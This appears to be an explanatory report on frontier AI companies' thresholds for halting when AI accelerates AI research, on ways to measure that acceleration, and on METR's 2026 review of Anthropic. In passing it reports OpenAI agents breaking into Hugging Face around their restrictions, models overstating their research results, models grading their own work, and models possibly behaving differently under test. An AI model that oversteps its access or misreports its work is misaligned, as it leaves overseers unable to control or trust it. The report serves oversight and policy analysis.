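
### What a company must do when it crosses a threshold

Of the company thresholds, only OpenAI's Critical level calls directly for a halt. The others mainly require better security, a written safety argument or a report.

| Threshold | Required response |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI can replace all research staff, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Report on the risks, with outside review if the public version leaves out important information; delay development only under certain competitive conditions |
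| OpenAI, High: like an engineering assistant for every researcher | Tighten security |
| OpenAI, Critical: superhuman research agent, or a model generation in a fifth of the time | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind: substantial acceleration, or automation of any AI research team | Stronger security and a safety case, including for large-scale internal use; no automatic halt |
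| Proposal: two-month time horizon | Halt |

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It removed that unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026. An executive explained that it made no sense to bind the company "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

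Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise its old policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But a promise that a company can withdraw as the danger approaches is a weak halt trigger. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had written that it was struggling to rule out the entry-level threshold. This shows that the old rules were beginning to matter, though not that the difficulty caused the change.

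Anthropic's present policy requires a delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a model that crosses the research threshold, or will very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

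Neither duty applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it would be free not to. If every company adopted the same conditions, each could cite the others as its reason to continue. To address this, Anthropic says outside bodies, probably governments, should judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers.

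Anthropic's disclosure rules apply in every case. The company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If a report covers a model over the research threshold and omits information that an outside expert would need to judge the risk, at least one independent reviewer must see an almost complete version. Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish an assessment within 30 days. The reviewer may disagree publicly but cannot stop the company. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development and search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI, but it presents such plans as goals rather than firm commitments.

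OpenAI's wording is stronger, although the halt would last only "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this would let OpenAI end the halt by specifying the safeguards and controls without implementing them. Another part of the framework partly addresses this by requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. But an internal advisory group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice.

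OpenAI also decides whether a model has reached the threshold. According to the critique, outside groups helped test GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking abilities, but none assessed self-improvement. A company can misjudge its own models even without meaning to cheat. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

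Another clause, which the critique calls an "escape hatch", lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the competitor's release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions have some value, particularly the announcement, which would expose the decision to criticism. But being safer than the least careful developer is a low standard, and OpenAI would judge most of the conditions itself. Lowering the requirements could also end the halt sooner, since the halt depends on what safeguards OpenAI requires.

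OpenAI has set a precedent for how it treats a Critical threshold, though in hacking rather than self-improvement. Its framework prescribes the same halt for both. After the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might be Critical, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Smaller training runs continued, as did some work on Astra under stricter security. On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra was Critical in hacking and described the safeguards for its release (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). In this case, "halt further development" meant a partial slowdown while OpenAI improved its protections. The company might respond more strongly to self-improvement, but the framework's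 wording doesn't require it to.

OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework and that it would revise the framework, but it does not seem to have published a replacement. In late September it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In November it assessed GPT-6.2 Astra against the old levels and rated it High for self-improvement, the first model it had released at that level, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI had written in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical in any category, but Astra apparently developed its hacking ability before that update.

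The November assessment also suggests that OpenAI still lacks a specific test for Critical self-improvement. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists evaluations for Critical biological and hacking abilities. Under self-improvement, it lists evaluations for the High threshold and some "additional informational assessments", but none specifically for Critical.

OpenAI's new approach may rely less on thresholds. It now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration. A developer would then have to justify continuing each run, whether or not anyone had shown that AI research was accelerating. But someone would still have to decide when the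 argument was good enough, and OpenAI's early guidelines are not yet binding.

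## Can the threshold be detected before it is crossed?

Early signs are poor predictors of the situations that the company thresholds describe, such as AI replacing the research staff or doubling the pace of progress. A test of research skill is a leading indicator, because a model can pass it before its developer's research speeds up, but nobody knows which score corresponds to which speed-up. The pace of progress is a lagging indicator, which measures acceleration directly but only after it has begun. A government that acts on test scores may therefore halt research that was never going to accelerate, but if it waits for progress to speed up, it may act too late.

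### What a delay costs

Suppose that AI capability doubles every T months, and that L months pass between a model crossing the threshold and training coming to a stop. Capability grows in the meantime:

growth during the delay = 2^(L/T)

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a three-month delay gives an L/T of 0.83, so the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.8 during the delay. If the threshold were today's best horizon of 27 hours, models would be completing 48-hour tasks by the time training stopped.

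| Delay | Growth if capability doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 100 times |

The last column is there because the formula treats T as fixed, but the trigger is meant for when T is shrinking.

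The delay includes the time an evaluator needs to get access to the model, test it and analyse the results, and the time someone then needs to decide what to do. Testing alone typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Anthropic's risk reports come out every three to six months, and OpenAI's lagging indicator is met only after a faster pace has lasted "several months".

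If the delay is known, a government can set the trigger lower to compensate. To stop training at a two-month horizon (334 working hours) with a six-month delay, it would need to act at about 105 hours. On the present trend, public models would reach 105 hours in about seven months and 334 hours in about 13. Acting earlier also means relying on weaker evidence, so the quality of the early tests matters a great deal.

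### Tests of research skill

METR's time horizons are the best-known leading indicator. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks. For many of the longest tasks, it estimates the time instead. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. The agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline. The agent's horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. In March 2025, the best public models had horizons of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that today's models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

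These tasks suit AI better than much real research does, because they have clear instructions and a program can score them. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole. The human times also come from people new to the project. An engineer who has spent two years on a company's training code might fix in an hour what takes a contractor a day, so a 27-hour horizon may correspond to far fewer hours of an insider's work.

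The estimates for the best models are also imprecise. In January 2026, METR's collection included 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them (METR, 2026). According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate, horizons take 13 months to grow from the bottom of that range to the top. METR has since added longer tasks, which should make its estimates more precise.

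The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. That would shift by about four months the date when models reach any given horizon. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which might change the growth rate too, and the check couldn't rule this out.

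Equal multiples of human time don't always represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, equal multiples of time add roughly equal difficulty, which is mildly reassuring about today's figures, but this may not hold for tasks that take people months.

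Tests also saturate, meaning the best models pass nearly everything and their scores no longer show which is more capable. On CORE-Bench, a model has to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic reports that AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test 15 months later. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

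Evaluators can write harder tasks, but long ones are slow to prepare. Timing three people on one 200-hour task takes 600 hours of skilled work. Even if all three start on the same day and succeed at the first attempt, they need five weeks, during which AI horizons grow by a quarter. Preparation takes longer as tasks get longer, but AI horizons don't take longer to double.

A test without a maximum score avoids saturation. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it run about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved and doesn't represent a gain in real training. Companies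 have already optimised their real training code heavily, so there is much less left to improve.

A further problem for any test is that models may recognise it and behave differently from how they would at work.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

People still choose most of the goals, so a test of research taste (the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing) could be a better warning than a test of coding. Tests of research taste have so far given conflicting results.

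*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on eight open-ended research tasks. The models designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The baseline for each task was the best attempt among 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline in its use of experiment compute, and AI's efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This bears directly on the dispute about scarce computing, because if AI can learn as much from half the chips, a company has in effect doubled its experiment compute without buying any. But the study covered only eight tasks, and it isn't clear that the advantage would carry over to experiments that occupy thousands of chips.

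Results were much less impressive on *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which asks models to pick the better of two proposals for safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing over 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Wang (2026) reran the test in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A regulator relying on TASTE would have seen no progress in research taste during the months when TasteVal showed it doubling.

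Feedback may explain part of the difference, because a model that designs experiments can learn from the results, while a model that compares proposals has to judge them without testing them. The subjects also differ, and even experts find it hard to establish the value of a safety proposal. Results on METR's new judgement tasks were more like those on TASTE. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

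Another approach is to have AI attempt a real piece of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results when they wrote them up, so agents' own reports may be unreliable for tracking automation.

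Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the problem. Their training data already included the human method, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from research ability. This kind of test stops being useful for a different reason than a benchmark does. Once the discovery enters the training data, the test no longer measures invention, and the evaluator has to find another unpublished discovery.

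In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Two attempts are weak evidence about how often agents fail, because agents that succeed half the time would still fail both attempts in one case out of four. The results also date from July, and the time horizons METR measures have more than doubled since.

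Even a reliable test of invention could warn too late. Anthropic argues that important new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could greatly accelerate research while still failing Epoch AI's test. A company with a few people who had good ideas and many agents that were good at fixing things might already be making progress twice as fast as before.

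### Productivity trials

A randomised trial can measure how much AI helps people at work. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

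The tools from that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is not evidence of how AI affects developers' speed today. It still matters that the developers believed the tools had sped them up, even after doing the work.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* covers a larger follow-up trial. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. However, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. The remaining tasks were probably those where AI helped least, so METR thought the true benefit was likely higher.

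This kind of trial therefore gets harder to run as AI gets more useful. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest including teams of AI alone as well as people working with AI, which might avoid the problem because nobody in either group has to give up their tools. The difference between the two groups' results shows what people still contribute. If it fell close to zero on realistic research tasks, the company would be near the point that Planned Obsolescence describes, where it could dismiss its technical staff and hardly slow down. The trial would still take considerable resources, because it needs skilled people and a wide range of tasks, and the result would depend on which people and tasks the evaluator chose.

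### Staff surveys and company records

AI companies can observe real research without building a test. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much.

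Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also expects the true effect in March was somewhat lower than fourfold, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. In METR's first trial, developers thought they had taken 80% of the usual time when they had taken 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers did the same, a reported fourfold gain would really be about 2.7 times. The error need not be the same size in a different group with much better tools, but the example suggests that a threshold shouldn't depend on a survey alone.

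The code figures are also a poor measure of research speed. If writing code takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes that part eight times as fast, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of about 1.5 times. People also have to check what AI writes, and Anthropic reports that code review has become a new bottleneck. The company also has more ideas and tools than it can pursue.

AI also makes some tasks quick enough to be worth doing for the first time. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error to a thousandth of its former rate. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic cites these useful fixes as work that wouldn't have been done otherwise, so they didn't save anyone four years. A company that adds up the human time such tasks would have taken will greatly exaggerate how much faster its main research is moving.

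Research progress can also slow while the productivity gain from AI stays constant. Cotra points out that researchers who find the easy ideas sooner also reach the hard ones sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to sustain a faster pace. If staff reported the same fourfold gain every year, progress would probably be falling back towards its old rate.

OpenAI's records have similar problems. In mid-August 2026, its agents did 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every human workday in the research organisation, but an agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. By November the median was $2,400, and the heaviest users reached $23,000 (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run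 checks*). Spending is an input to research, so it can quadruple in a few months either because agents have become useful or because researchers have started running several at once to see which does best.

How often agents succeed at real tasks is more informative. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But the success rate also depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. It can stay flat during rapid progress if researchers assign harder tasks as the agents improve, and it can rise without any progress if they learn to avoid tasks that agents fail at. Sorting tasks by length reduces this problem, though tasks of the same length can still differ a great deal in difficulty.

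Success rates also depend on how success is judged. OpenAI used an AI classifier for its September figures and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. At Anthropic, Claude itself judged whether sessions had succeeded, and it put the success rate on the most open-ended tasks at 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A model judging its own work may overlook the mistakes it made. People could estimate how often this happens by checking a random sample.

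September's data also indicate roughly how much people still contribute. Over the previous six months, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Both figures would be worth tracking because they should change before AI could run the research alone.

A company can decide which of these figures to publish, and outsiders can't easily check them. Even when METR had unusual access to Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

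### Waiting for progress to speed up

Tracking the pace of progress avoids most of these problems because it measures what matters, but it takes time. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20. After three months, they are only 2.5 points above the old trend. If new models often land two or three points above or below the trend, nobody can be confident that anything has changed. After six months, the difference is five points, which is clearer. But if the faster pace means that time horizons double every 1.8 months, they would grow tenfold during those six months.

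The cause of an acceleration can also be unclear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability, which seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. AI gave engineers no clear benefit even in early 2025, so automated research is very unlikely to have been the main cause. A trigger based only on speed might have gone off in 2024 because people had found a better way to train models.

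The acceleration may also have been limited to some kinds of task. Epoch AI cautions that its measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. An index with the wrong mix of tasks could therefore show an acceleration that doesn't extend to research, or miss one limited to skills it doesn't measure.

A halt could still rely on a lagging indicator if the first stage of the acceleration were harmless. In Burtsev's simulations, for instance, the loop can become self-sustaining at a modest level of capability, which might leave time to confirm it and respond. But this requires the acceleration to start well below the dangerous level, and nobody can know beforehand whether it will.

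### Measuring whether people can keep up

Measures of speed leave out one of the two worries behind the proposed halt, which is that people will lose their understanding and control of the research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define a quantity for this:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Oversight here means understanding the research and using that understanding to control it. Suppose agents run 100 experiments a week and each should get an hour of a person's attention. If the staff spend 80 hours a week on this, oversight falls short by 20 hours. If the agents then run 300 experiments a week and staff hours stay the same, the gap grows to 220 hours. The gap can also shrink, because better models may make fewer errors and AI tools can help people find those that remain.

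No instrument measures the gap directly in hours. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that together would track automation, the pace of progress and the gap. The table gives their view of how feasible each metric is, based for the last three on their advice about where to start.

| What to measure | What it could reveal | How practical |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research skill | AI could take over more of the research | Highly |
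| Trials of AI, people and mixed teams | People contribute less than before | Moderately |
| How often monitoring catches an agent told to sabotage research | Monitoring is weaker than the company thought | Low to moderate |
| Tests for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour | Models need closer supervision | Highly |
| Computing needed to reach a fixed score | Methods are improving faster | Moderate to high |
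| Staff surveys | AI helps some teams more than others | Highly |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | People are handing over important choices | Low to moderate |
| How researchers spend their time | Reviewing AI's work is replacing research | Moderately |
| Defects in code and analysis produced by AI | Errors are getting past reviewers | Low to moderate |
| Attempts by AI to subvert real research | More supervision is needed | Low to moderate |
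| Number of researchers and the spread in their performance | Fewer people do or supervise the work | Moderate to high |
| How the company divides its computing | More of it goes to running AI researchers | Fairly easy |
| Computing's share of research spending | Machines are replacing labour | Fairly easy |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | AI has more freedom to act alone | Fairly easy |

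The metrics that are easy to collect mostly measure how much work is automated, while those that directly test oversight are harder to collect. To count defects, for instance, a company has to label which work came from AI, agree on what a defect is, and follow a sample long enough for mistakes to emerge. But a defect count could answer questions that simpler records leave open. For example, Anthropic's staff correct Claude less often than they did a year ago, which could mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes or that people have stopped checking its work. Counting defects in the work that nobody corrected would help to show which.

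Most of the metrics are ambiguous on their own. A company might need fewer researchers as AI takes over their tasks, or it might hire more because each one can now direct many agents. Computing's share of spending rises with automation, but also when chips get more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. They would be much more worried if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while its work contained more defects than if only one of these changes occurred.

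Some of this can be measured now. Companies can survey their safety and capability teams separately to see whether AI helps one more than the other. They already know how many researchers they employ and how much they spend on pay and computing. OpenAI has published the growth in the share of its research computing that runs its coding models, so at least one company can track how it divides its computing. Outsiders can estimate some of these figures from public information. For sensitive ones, such as AI's part in major decisions, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals.

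The permission lists could give the earliest warning, because a company has to grant a permission before an agent can legitimately use it. A government could ask companies to tell it before they let agents start a large training run, or change the monitoring system, without a person's approval. It wouldn't have to wait for a test result or six months of data. But the list only records the formal rules. If a person has to approve each training run but accepts whatever the agents propose, the list will show no change. It also won't show when an agent gets around its restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

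## What did outside evaluators find at Anthropic in 2026?

AI companies hold most of the evidence about how fast AI research is accelerating, so a threshold can work only if outsiders can check the companies' claims about themselves. METR tried to do this at Anthropic in 2026. It reviewed the risk reports that Anthropic published in February and August, and spent eleven weeks making its own measurements of the acceleration.

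### The February report

In a February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR accepted this conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it, partly because the staff survey was weak and the report neglected acceleration short of full automation. If METR had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

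Two things METR had learned since the release of Opus 4.6 persuaded it. Its own tests indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. But the lack of reports is informative only because the public could use Opus 4.6. If a company keeps its best research model in-house, nobody outside can report whether it has automated a field.

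Readers also couldn't see much of the evidence the February report relied on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of AI research, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey. METR knew some of this material from other work with Anthropic. It advised the company to survey more people, offer more precise answer options and report more leading indicators.

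### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its second report, published on 14 August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its best tests of research tasks had saturated. The company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports. Doubling the pace of progress is one of the two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold.

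METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

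The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader could easily have thought that Anthropic was well below the threshold, when it was about 1.5% below on that indicator. No current method can measure the pace of research that precisely. A company that has to report only whether it is above or below a threshold can present a very uncertain estimate as reassurance that it has not crossed it yet.

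Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had already argued in July that coding agents alone were making Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa applied several standard economic models to the eightfold rise in merged code, and all supported this estimate. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagreed with the conclusion. Even if Kwa was right, Anthropic could have been below its threshold, because the threshold concerns the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity.

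The August report was also out of date when it appeared. It covered events only up to 15 July, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR published its review on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after that cutoff. AI time horizons currently double roughly every 16 weeks.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's own assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took about two and a half full-time staff, who held around 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They also saw measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

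The data included benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released and the dates when most employees could start using them. These dates allow internal and public models to be placed on the same timeline. Someone who tracks only public launches could miss months of progress, or mistake a change in the company's release schedule for a change in its research. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on scores that Anthropic had recorded.

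Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Companies can supply such data fairly easily, so outside checks depend on a company's continued agreement as well as on how hard something is to measure.

METR was not fully independent of Anthropic either. One team member had discussed a job with the company and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions might affect its future access to companies.

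### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This overall judgement drew on benchmark scores and on evidence that METR could not publish.

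The part that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR fitted one trend to the scores before October 2025 and another to the scores since, and the second rises 1.9 times as fast. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which redraws METR's chart in several ways, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. That implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year, so Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at the old pace in the last year.

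*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects some earlier estimates, most of which were lower. For example, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

| Estimate | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's private August report, one indicator, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report | At least 1.5 |
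| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses of AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The 95% interval makes the main result look more certain than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the index. To combine many benchmarks into one number, an index has to estimate how much harder one task is than another. The harder it rates the hardest tasks relative to the rest, the larger the apparent progress when a model starts to solve them. Varying such assumptions produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

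Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make its later progress look fast by comparison.

All these figures concern tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. They show little about whether models are improving as quickly at deciding which experiment to run next. The benchmarks in AECI are also saturating, so the trend will become harder to measure when measuring it matters most.

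### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called the estimate substantially uncertain.

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This answers part of Todd's doubt about Mythos Preview, which was that Anthropic might simply have trained an unusually large model. But METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. Its 80% figure refers to why progress was still fast a year later.

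Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Given this disagreement, an outsider was unlikely to settle the question with 15 interviews.

Anthropic staff who answered informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People who like the model may be more likely to answer such a poll.

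METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life", early indications that it might soon do so. The acceleration METR measured therefore came mainly from AI helping people, well before full automation. METR had accused the February report of overlooking this case.

### What Anthropic redacted

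Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists three kinds of evidence that Anthropic withheld: key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR couldn't clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what they hid. Its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also missing, as Cotra points out.

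Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the cofounder who oversees the company's scaling policy, publicly acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

This concern is reasonable, because an estimate of which methods improved training most would be useful to any competitor, and publishing it could speed up the race that a halt is meant to slow. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping the same facts secret, and an outsider can't tell which motive was behind a particular redaction. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

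METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing all of it might therefore not have settled the matter.

The threshold in Anthropic's policy is met only if the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration, which depends on whether a bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, will soon get in the way. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and he supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company to see the rest.

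### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

On the day it released the assessment, METR also published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which addresses the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Both can be true because the threshold measures how fast research is moving, while the risk also depends on what the models can do and how well people control them. As an early warning, the threshold is supposed to be crossed before the danger arrives. But METR's verdict is a problem for a proposal to halt at this threshold, because training would stop when even the outside evaluator considers the risk low. Supporters of a halt could reply that waiting until the risk is high would leave too little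 time, especially if an outside verdict takes 16 weeks.

In the same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in the securities filing for its sale of shares to the public. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the sale could be the largest ever. The wording of the filing reveals little about Anthropic's motive, because a company selling shares has a reason to make its technology sound impressive but can also get into legal trouble for leaving out a serious risk.

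Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, on the grounds that METR found progress to be about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, and that the policy requires little more than this. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted version.

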